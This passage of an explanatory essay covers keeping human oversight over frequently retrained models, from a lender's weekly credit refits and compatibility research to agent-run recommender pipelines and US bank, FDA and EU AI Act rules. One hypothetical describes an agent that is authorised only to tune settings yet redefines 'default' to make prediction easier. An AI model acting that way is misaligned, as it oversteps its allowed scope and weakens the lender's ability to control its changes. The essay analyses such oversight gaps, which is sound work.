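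They also audited their own work and found a second gap. They could not reproduce their published figure that 57% of the tool's explanations stuck to the evidence it had seen, because they had not kept the individual answers and the code version on record did not exist when the run began. They now plan to record a digest with every response and exclude any run in which it changes. The lender should do the same with every score, because a version number recorded only at release shows what the engineers intended to run, which may differ from what actually ran.

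### When an update makes people's knowledge out of date

Loan officers who work with a model for months may learn where it goes wrong. An update can make that knowledge false even while it makes the model more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a 95% accurate system and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts it for those patients.

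They tested the idea with a game. Online workers saw 150 objects, and an AI called Marvin labelled each as defective or not. The worker could accept the label, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if he was wrong, or use a guaranteed method that earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per object

Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. A worker who knew exactly where it failed and accepted its answers everywhere else would earn 3.2 cents an object.

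Halfway through the experiment, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update removed errors without adding any, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For another group, the update also introduced new errors. These workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn again where Marvin made mistakes.

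The payoffs explain how this can happen. Take the worst case, in which Marvin becomes right on all the objects that a worker has learned to avoid and all his new errors fall among those she accepts. If she doesn't notice, she accepts 65% of objects correctly and 15% wrongly, and earns

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

If she knew the new version perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents. So the extra accuracy is worth 0.2 cents to a fully informed worker, but out-of-date knowledge can cost 3 cents or more.

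The game was designed so that expertise in the task was useless and only knowledge of the model, Marvin, mattered. Real loan officers also know about borrowers, which gives them some protection when the model changes. But the workers in the game learned after each object whether they had been right, while a loan officer waits a year. Officers therefore can't relearn a model's errors from outcomes if a new version arrives every week. Many may never have learned those errors, in which case they have little knowledge to lose.

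### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version was right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 720 of those 800. Then C, the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, is 0.9. The new version would be more accurate overall if it also got 130 of the other 200 cases right, for a total of 850, but it would still make 80 new errors on cases where people had reason to trust the model.

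Ordinary retraining scored badly on this measure. The researchers trained one model on 200 cases and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. For logistic regression on credit risk, the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but C was 0.66, so the new model was wrong on about a third of the cases the old one had got right. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and C was 0.40. These are severe tests, because a weekly version doesn't have 25 times as much data as the one before it.

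Small losses can add up, though. Suppose each weekly version still gets right 99.5% of the cases the previous version got right. If the new errors are spread evenly across those cases and later versions never correct them, an officer who learned the model in January will find a year later that it still gets right only about 77% of the cases it got right then (0.995^52 ≈ 0.77).

The remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose is to change what the program minimises when it fits the new version:

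total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The second term penalizes new errors more than old ones, by an amount that λ sets. Low values of λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high values clearly reduced accuracy. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well because the new model also copied the old one's misplaced confidence. The lender's gate could also calculate C, but only on loans with known outcomes, which are a year old.

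Later work has refined the measure more than it has tested the effect on people. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty for each user, because an update harms only those who relied on the answers it makes wrong. Its best variant improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the results listed for individual users ranged from about 4% to 60%.

Hospitals often use a model to rank patients, with no fixed cut-off between right and wrong. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore compare pairs consisting of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. Their measure is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new one also ranks correctly. It can't fall below

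(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

If the lender's AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.79, this minimum is 0.73, so an update that looks like a small improvement could in principle reverse 27% of the old model's correct rankings. In a test on intensive-care records, adding a compatibility term when fitting the model raised the measure by only 0.019, without a significant loss of AUC. The test compared models, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would make better decisions.

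### YouTube's agents that change the recommendation model

The lender's pipeline refits a model whose design stays the same until a person changes it. A newer kind of pipeline changes the design too. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Google that changes the models that choose videos on YouTube. Agents built on language models propose changes, write the code, train the new models and test them on live users.

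Two agents share a journal of all past experiments. The offline agent starts work every five minutes. It proposes changes, trains models with them and scores the results on recorded data. It works in three specialised roles:

1. The optimizer role changes the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training.
2. The architecture role changes the structure of the neural network, and can write new parts instead of choosing from a menu.
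3. The reward role changes the formula that turns users' behaviour, such as watch time, into the number the model learns to maximise.

The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, gives the best ones a share of live traffic, collects the results and ends the tests that look unpromising. Its written instructions include limits, such as not letting a named metric rise by more than 1%.

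The reward role is the most interesting for anyone who wants to keep control of a model, because it changes the goal, while the other two roles look for better ways of reaching one. It searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and then rewrites the reward formula. It compares rewards using a substitute measure, such as how well the model's predictions match long viewing. Comparing them by how well a model predicts each one would favor simple rewards such as clicks, which are easier to predict than complex ones.

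The effects are small, as is usual for a product this mature.

| Part of YouTube | What the agents changed | Site-wide metric | Metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Training algorithm | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| First | Training made four times faster | −0.01%* | +0.06%* |
| First | Training made twice as fast again | +0.01%* | +0.09% |
| First | Network structure | +0.06% | +0.14% |
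| First | Refinement of that structure | −0.02%* | +0.12% |
| First | New signal in the reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| First | Settings of the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |
| Second | Training algorithm | +0.03% | +0.16% |
| Second | Network structure | +0.08% | +1.10% |

\* Not statistically significant.

As measured by the site-wide metric, the agents' improvements beat an average of 64% of the launches made on the same part of the site over six months. By the local metric, they beat 73%. In two weeks, the agents found reward settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to find in several months of searching.

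Throughput rose from between 1 and 10 experiments a week to about 100. Wang and colleagues put the engineers' time at one to ten hours per experiment under the old method and zero under the new one. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. People now only give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics that the online agent has collected.

The paper gives good evidence that such agents can find changes that improve a large product's metrics, but almost none about the final review. It doesn't report how long the review takes, how often a reviewer rejects a change, or whether anyone reads the code as well as the metrics. The figure of zero hours can hardly include this review. If each of 100 experiments a week needed an hour of review, the work would occupy two and a half people full time, though probably only the best candidates reach review.

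Metrics also give a reviewer little basis for approving a new reward. The added signal indicates whether a user is actively engaging with content. A reviewer who sees +0.05% and +0.17% learns that people responded as hoped on two metrics, which the paper does not name. To decide whether YouTube should reward active engagement, the reviewer would have to read the formula and think about who engages and why.

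Useless changes can also look like improvements by chance. If a pipeline tested 100 useless changes live each week at the usual 5% significance level, two or three would look like improvements every week, about as many changes as the lender's gate would pass in a year.

YouTube can measure its results within days or weeks, but the lender's agents would have to optimize for an early substitute for default, such as a missed first payment. They could become very good at screening out borrowers who miss that payment while failing to screen out those who default later.

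### What agents change when people leave them to it

*EvoRec*, a 2026 paper by Mu, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba, lists "human-free operation" as one of three desired properties. One agent looks for ideas in published research and in the system's own history, another writes the code and runs the training, and a third turns experience into written rules for later rounds. A fourth coordinates them for up to 50 rounds. In a seven-day test on an advertising platform in Southeast Asia, with 20% of users in each group, the resulting model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%.

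The paper describes no human review between the agents' work and the live test. A week of revenue and clicks also can't show whether users grew tired of the advertisements or regretted what they bought. The result is useful evidence that agents can raise short-term revenue, but not that they can work without supervision.

Knowing what kinds of changes such agents make would help reviewers. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on three language models 12 hours at a time to improve six published recommendation models, then classified 4,425 of the agents' experiments.

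| Type of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining several models (ensembles) | 59.0% |
| Tuning numerical settings | 26.2% |
| Training procedure | 6.6% |
| Input features | 4.2% |
| Model architecture | 3.1% |
| Objective function | 1.0% |

The agents improved the models by 16.1% on average, mostly through routine engineering. This is partly reassuring, since engineers understand what tuning does. Ensembles are harder to review, because a reviewer has to follow several models and the rule that combines them instead of a single model.

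The last row is the most useful because it covers changes to the objective function, which defines what a model is trained to optimize. The agents changed it in only about 44 experiments. At that rate, a pipeline running 100 experiments a week would change it about once a week, and a person could carefully read every change. YouTube's system would produce more of these changes, since one of its roles exists to change the reward. The percentages are approximate because one of the three language models under test classified the experiments.

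Tian and colleagues also found that agents did 13.35% better on average with ideas from published research and competition winners than with their own. An organisation that lets its engineers' understanding of its models decline may therefore lose the source of its best improvements as well as a safeguard.

### When automation makes a model easier to inspect

So far, the comparison has made the hand-built model look better than it may be in practice. Its builder may have left the company, and she may be the only person who knows why she dropped 3,000 loans from the data. When a process relies on spreadsheets filled in by hand, as JPMorgan's did, no one can be sure that rerunning it will give the same answer.

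A good pipeline records what it changed and why. EvoRec stores the hypothesis, code change, training log, results and verdict for every round, including the failures, and links each of its written rules to the experiments that support it. YouTube's agents must submit every proposal as a short explanation and a change to the existing configuration. A typical change affects about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand, so an engineer could read it quickly. A language model writes the explanation and may be wrong about why the change works, but an engineer can check the explanation against the changed lines.

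A pipeline also makes experiments easier to run. A validator who suspects the missed-payment column can refit last month's version without it in an afternoon. She can run all 52 of last year's versions on the same test loans, or plot one coefficient across the year, which would give her only two points if the model were built by hand twice a year. If the coefficient stays near 0.7 for 40 weeks and then falls to 0.16, she knows which week's data to examine.

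With complete records, a model that changes every week is probably easier to investigate than most hand-built models, but someone still needs a reason to investigate it. The journal at YouTube and the memory in EvoRec exist mainly to help agents plan their next experiments, and neither paper reports how often a person reads them.

### Five ways to keep up with the versions

The lender can release new versions less often, make each one quicker to understand, or accept that people will study only some of them. The hours below are assumptions consistent with the 20-hour review.

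| Remedy | Hours a year | What it does well | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly release with full review | 12 × 20 = 240 | Someone understands every version before it is replaced | Data up to a month older |
| Review of 13 weekly versions together, each quarter | 4 × 30 = 120 | Shows gradual change and sudden jumps | A bad version may have served for weeks |
| Simpler model, full weekly review | 52 × 8 = 416 | Builders, validators and officers can all follow it | Possibly some accuracy |
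| Weekly summary of changes | 52 × 1 = 52 | Shows what is new in time to act | Faults that every version shares |
| Deep review of four random versions | 4 × 20 = 80 | Can find faults that nobody thought to summarise | Most faults that last a week or two |

Monthly release looks like the best compromise for this lender. The outcomes in its training data are already a year old, so another three or four weeks matter little, and its officers get a month with each version. A company fighting bots or fraud could not wait that long.

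Simpler models deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of speed, because they help everyone listed in the earlier table. An officer can learn that a simple model treats irregular income as risky and explain this to an applicant. Simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, as in the COVID-19 study. Where a complex model is much more accurate, the lender has to weigh that gain against slower reviews.

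A change summary should start with the decisions that changed. "The new version refuses 400 people whom the old one approves, and 250 of them are self-employed" helps a validator more than a page of coefficients. The summary could also give the compatibility score and list the groups with the most new errors, so that officers know where their experience with the old version no longer applies. Bansal and colleagues doubt that users can retrain after every update when updates are frequent, or that a program can always describe the changes in terms people understand. Both doubts apply less to a simple model released monthly.

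Random deep review works well against faults that last. If the lender picks four of the year's 52 versions, it has an 8% chance of examining a fault that appears in only one version. The chance rises to 59% for a fault that persists through ten versions and 94% for one that lasts half a year. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, and the builders should not know in advance which versions the lender will pick.

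The lender could also combine these remedies. Monthly releases, with a one-hour summary of each version and a deep review of four chosen at random, would take only 92 hours a year. That is a little over twice the time its analysts spent on two hand-built versions, but eight of the year's 12 versions would get no more than an hour of anyone's attention.

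## Deciding which changes need a person's approval: rules for banks, medical devices and the EU

Even with monthly releases, the lender's analysts can study only a few versions a year in depth, so the lender needs a rule for which changes require a person's approval. Regulators need one too, because they examine a model on one date and the pipeline keeps changing it afterwards. The rule must define when a changed model counts as a new one. Counting every refit as a new model would give the lender 52 to review each year. But if refits never count, a model approved in 2026 could gradually become one that nobody has examined and still be treated as approved.

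How much of the formula a change alters can be a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In the earlier example, a collections office stopped sending its files and the pipeline lowered the intercept by 0.5. The lender still refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 9.5%, but changing that one number means that applicants whom the old version put at up to 14.8% now get loans. A full refit can alter every coefficient slightly and change hardly any decisions.

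Regulators have taken three approaches.

| Approach | Where it applies | When a person has to look | Who judges that first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review in proportion to risk | US banks | When the model matters enough and the change is large enough | The bank |
| Approval of a change plan in advance | US medical devices | Before release for the plan, and later for changes outside it | The manufacturer, under a plan the regulator has authorised |
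| Fresh assessment after a substantial change | High-risk AI systems in the EU | When an unplanned change affects compliance, or the system's purpose changes | The company that built the system |

### The yearly review at US banks

From 2011 until April 2026, US banks used *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is based on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the competence, incentives and influence to find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. At the lender, an analyst whose bonus depends on releasing on time has the competence but a poor incentive, and a junior validator whom the release team can ignore has no influence. An automated gate can block a release, which many junior validators cannot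 do, but it tests only what somebody thought to include.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. The yearly review might only confirm that earlier validation still held. For a pipeline, the review time depends on which changes count as material. If the lender treats the pipeline as one model and its refits as routine, one 20-hour review covers all 52 versions, but if each refit is a material change, the lender needs 52 reviews, or 1,040 hours.

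The guidance also recommended comparing an adjusted model and the original against the same real outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. The lender could run this test on its year-old applications. For models that predict far ahead, banks were to add early-warning measures, such as the lender's count of missed first payments.

The two agencies were sceptical of relying on users' complaints, because people seldom challenge a result that benefits them. Loan officers whose pay depends on the number of loans they approve will complain about a version that refuses too many applicants, but they have less reason to complain about one that approves too many, which costs the lender more. The agencies treated overrides as useful evidence, and regarded a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a common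 sign that a model needed revision. Consistent improvement is the better sign, because two lenders with the same override rate can have very different models.

A 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for bank examiners came closer to a rule for pipelines. IBM's *モデル・リスク管理に対するOCCの期待の進化*, an article in Japanese about the booklet, points out that the design of a continuously trained model can drift unnoticed. The details it lists include the recalibration process and the limits within which a change counts as a routine update and needs no validation.

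The lender could set such limits itself. It might release a version without review if every parameter is within 0.2 of its value in a version that analysts have studied, and if the two versions lead to different decisions for fewer than 2% of applicants. Two of the earlier faults would have exceeded the first limit. The failed credit lookups cut the coefficient for a missed payment from 0.7 to 0.16, and the missing collections files moved the intercept by 0.5. A real recession could also exceed the limits, so an analyst would have to find out whether a recession or a fault was the cause. The lender has to compare each new version with the same studied version, because if it used the previous release instead, the model could get gradually worse without exceeding either limit.

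### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and the handbook booklet that described limits for routine updates, though a bank can still set such limits.

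The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which objective experts should examine a model throughout its life. These experts need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get the model changed. Most of the differences from the earlier guidance concern timing and force.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
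|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Each model at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Changed models | Validate material changes | Frequency and scope of changes help determine when and how to validate |
| Before first use | Validate in proportion to risk, or record why this isn't feasible and add other controls | Generally validate first, with exceptions such as an urgent business need |
| Departing from the guidance | Examiners long treated the text as binding, according to the law firm Davis Polk | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |
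| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |

If a bank has to use a model before validation is finished, the new guidance recommends paying closer attention to the model's limitations, telling the people concerned, and adding controls such as limits on use. The lender could limit use by giving an unvalidated version only 5% of applications. But if it relied on this exception every week, no version would be validated before use.

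The meaning of "first use" is less clear for a pipeline. Each weekly version could be a model with its own first use, or the whole pipeline could be one model, first used when the lender switched it on. The second reading fits the text better. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative "method, system, or approach", and it lists the frequency and scope of model changes among the factors that affect when validation happens. That factor would make little sense if every change produced a new model. Under this reading, the lender validates the pipeline before launch and decides for itself how often to validate it again.

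A validator could fairly argue from the guidance that a model which changes every week needs more frequent validation. The head of lending could reply, just as fairly, that nobody can validate 52 versions a year properly, and that the guidance allows for "practical constraints". The stronger case is for more frequent but lighter checks, because the guidance also ties the rigour of validation to how much a model matters, and this one decides 10,000 applications a week.

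The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so we assume the lender belongs to one. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

Critics of the 2011 guidance thought compliance had become a routine. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes heavy spending on periodic validation and documentation, and feedback that the guidance was being applied more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at small banks. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks in an October bulletin that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. That is sensible for a simple model that hardly changes. A yearly deadline also did little to control a pipeline that produced a new version every week, since 51 versions could pass between reviews.

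On the other hand, a bank that drops a useful review now faces no criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. This protects the bank's finances better than it protects applicants. If a lender wrongly refuses 3% of applicants, it loses a little business but remains financially sound. The applicants would have to rely on lending law and on somebody noticing the wrongful refusals.

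### When an agent rewrites a covered model

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which makes it unclear how it applies to pipelines like the one at YouTube. Suppose the lender uses an agent built on a language model to rewrite the code of its credit model and choose new variables. The guidance covers the resulting model, because it is still a logistic regression and therefore a traditional statistical model, but it doesn't cover the agent that wrote it.

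The guidance excludes agentic systems but doesn't address credit models that an agent writes or edits, so their status is a matter of interpretation. The most natural reading is that the exclusion covers only the agent, and the lender would validate the new credit model as if an employee had written it. The guidance could also be read as treating the agent and the model as a single agentic system, which would exclude both. That reading is less convincing because a bank could then remove any credit model from the guidance by letting an agent edit it.

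Validation becomes harder even on the first reading. Under the Federal Reserve's text, a model's design is the product of a developer's judgement, and validators are to assess the choices, assumptions and data selection behind it. An employee who added a variable can explain why, but an agent's stated reason may not be what led to the change. The validator would do better to rely on tests, such as refitting the model without the new variable and reading the files of applicants whose decisions change.

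For the agent itself, the guidance refers banks to their own risk management. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The agencies replied, in effect, that the technology was changing too fast for them to write general principles yet, and promised to ask banks for information first.

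### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for what everyone else calls AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, reproduces the OCC's four illustrative risk tiers:

| Tier | Examples relevant to a lender |
|---|---|
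| 1, critical | Credit decisions made in real time |
| 2, high | AI-assisted underwriting, and code assistance for changes to internal code or access to data |
| 3, moderate | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | General code assistance |

An agent that drafts changes to the lender's credit model for engineers to approve seems to belong in tier 2. If the agent can also release the model, and the model then decides applications without a loan officer, tier 1 seems closer. This is again an interpretation, because the examples aren't mandatory classifications. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the tiers apply to generative and agentic systems, and an ordinary credit model with no agent involved stays under the April guidance.

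The framework distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who watches a system and can step in. Both need the expertise, information, time and authority to stop an action. According to Greenberg Traurig, large volumes of approvals can undermine this oversight. An analyst who approves 100 of an agent's changes a week, at five minutes each, spends about a working day on them and probably understands few of them. The OCC warns banks against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Crowell & Moring add that a bank may have to substantiate its oversight with records of approvals and interventions. A log showing that the analyst approved every change within a minute would be poor evidence of oversight.

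The framework is also relevant to agents that change a model's goal, because activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the lender has authorised its agent to tune settings, and the agent changes the definition of default from three missed payments to two because that makes defaults easier to predict. Accuracy rises and the model passes every gate, but an examiner could still object under the framework if the lender had written down what the agent was allowed to change.

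Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a new permission can change an agent's risk even when the underlying model stays the same. If an engineer gives the lender's agent access to the release system, no version number changes, but the agent can now affect 10,000 applicants a week. Steptoe also reports that the OCC considers validation at a single point in time potentially insufficient for systems whose behaviour changes through updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications.

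The framework has no legal force of its own, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner who finds a weakness can raise it. But under standards that the OCC and the FDIC put into effect on 2 November 2026, a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, requires an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the agencies' test of material financial risk. A possible future violation isn't enough by itself. A practice can meet the financial test before any loss occurs, which matters for a lender whose losses take a year to appear.

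The bank must still follow existing law, whatever the framework's status. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that one of the OCC's scoring factors is whether a bank can trace an output well enough to meet obligations such as adverse action notices, which tell applicants why they were refused. An agent that adds 200 variables in a weekend can make those notices much harder to write truthfully.

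### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices, including some prediction models, before a company can sell them. A company that improves such a model may need to apply again. If a pipeline produced a new version every week, the company would still be preparing the application for one version when the next appeared.

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft covering all kinds of devices, traces the idea to a 2019 discussion paper and its legal basis to a December 2022 law. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification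 on version control* that this guidance added a section on version control. The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

Under an authorised plan, a manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. The plan applies in all three of the FDA's main routes to market, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Jha lists the plan's three parts in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. They can be illustrated with a model that warns nurses when a patient's risk of serious deterioration reaches 20%.

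1. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The manufacturer might propose to adjust the intercept for each hospital by up to 0.5 in either direction, and to refit the coefficients once a year on the same inputs.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. For the yearly refit, it might require 5,000 recent patients whom no earlier version has used, and a sensitivity no more than one percentage point below that of the version the FDA reviewed.
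3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. If the intercept rises by 0.5, patients whom the model used to put at 13.2% will now set off a warning, so nurses will get more alerts. If it falls by 0.5, a patient needs an old score of about 29% to set one off, and some who used to get a warning no longer will.

This moves human review from each version to the plan. The main advantage is that the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows the result. A team that chooses its test afterwards can nearly always find one that the new version passes. The plan also encourages the manufacturer to update a model that it might otherwise leave alone to avoid another application.

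This has the same weakness as any approval of a pipeline, because reviewers have to imagine the bad versions before they exist. In the example, the sensitivity test compares each new version with the original, which prevents sensitivity from gradually declining. A careful reviewer would also ask for a limit on false alarms, which the example lacks, because the yearly refit could otherwise double them and still pass.

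Most manufacturers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025, according to a research letter by Dabek and colleagues described in Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Eglovitch calls this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. Manufacturers may be avoiding the extra work of writing a plan while they try to get a first version to market. Many may also not intend to update their models, in which case they have no use for a plan. Saelmans and colleagues found updates for only seven of 56 clinical models. A manufacturer can also reasonably prefer to apply again once it knows what it wants to change. This takes little work if the model changes every few years, but a frequently retrained model needs a plan.

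### Substantial changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Before such a system goes into service, the company that developed it, called the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment. This checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. A lender that builds a model for its own use is the provider. Providers of credit-scoring systems do the assessment themselves, without an outside body.

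Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. For systems that keep learning in service, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

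A pipeline that refits a model every week is arguably a system that continues to learn, although each version is fixed while it is in use. The classification probably makes little difference, because the general definition also excludes planned changes. If the lender documents the data, method and performance limits for its weekly refit, an ordinary new version should need no new assessment.

This resembles the FDA's plan, except that no regulator approves the lender's version beforehand. The lender could be tempted to describe its planned changes so broadly that no change would count as unforeseen. A plan to "update the model as conditions require" would cover almost anything. The Act is binding law, and authorities can later demand the documentation and impose penalties, but they would normally do so only after applicants had been refused.

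Other articles apply all the time, however small the change:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. For a weekly model, a log without the version number would be nearly useless for this.
- Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provision gives them power over the use of the system, but does not require them to approve each version. Whether people can do this reliably is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed.
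- Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender has a loop of this kind, and its random 1% of extra approvals would be one way to address it.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. For the lender, that would mean early measures as well as final outcomes.

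These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Under a 2026 amendment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The delay gives companies time to prepare but leaves applicants without these protections until then.

A transitional rule makes the definition of a new model even more important. For most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches its pipeline in November 2027 could argue that weekly refits change the coefficients but never the design. If authorities accepted that argument, the model could stay outside the Act for years, even if all its coefficients changed.

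### Three changes to a lender's model and a hospital's

Three example changes make the rules easier to compare. The first is a new intercept, the second is a refit of all the coefficients on the same variables, and the third is a new data source. In the third, the lender adds spending records from applicants' bank accounts, and the manufacturer of the hospital model adds readings from a bedside monitor. The entries are interpretations of the rules, and a regulator could disagree with them.

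| Change | Lender, US bank guidance | Lender, EU AI Act | Hospital model, FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Routine within limits the bank has set, otherwise an analyst's review | No new assessment if planned and documented | No new application if the plan covers it, or if the change would not have needed one anyway |
| Full refit | Validate the pipeline first, then review selected versions and unusual ones | No new assessment if planned and within documented limits | No new application if the plan covers it and the version passes the tests |
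| New data source | Validate before use | New assessment likely if unplanned, because it affects the requirements on data | New application likely unless the plan described this source and its tests |

The intercept in the first row matters more than its lowest rank among the updates might suggest, because a shift of 0.5 changes who gets a loan and which patients set off a warning. A sensible rule for the lender would therefore limit how much decisions can change, as well as parameters.

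In practice, the approaches differ most in how they treat the full refit. US bank supervisors let the lender choose how many versions a person examines. In the EU, the lender can release every planned version without asking anyone, but it must first write the plan and remains legally bound by it. The hospital model's manufacturer needs the FDA to accept its tests first, and a refit that fails them can't be released under the plan. An odd coefficient that leaves accuracy unchanged, like the one for asthma, could pass under all three approaches unless the limits or tests cover coefficients.

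The third change rightly needs a person's approval under every approach. Bank-account records raise questions that accuracy tests can't settle, such as whether regular payments to a clinic should count against an applicant. Validators following the Federal Reserve's guidance would assess how the data was selected as part of the model's design. At the hospital, someone has to check whether every ward has the monitor, because a missing reading may only mean that the patient is in an older building.

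All of these classifications start from a change that someone at the lender or manufacturer decides to make. But suppose the credit bureau starts counting late phone bills as missed payments. The lender's code and list of data sources stay the same, and the next refit is a planned weekly update, but the missed-payments column now has a new meaning, which is close to having a new data source. Under a rule that sorts changes by what the engineers did, this would count as routine. A limit on how far the new version's coefficients and decisions can move from the reference is more likely to stop it, but only after the pipeline has learned from the altered records. Until then, the old version keeps scoring people by their phone bills, and the first person who could notice is probably the loan officer who opens the credit report.
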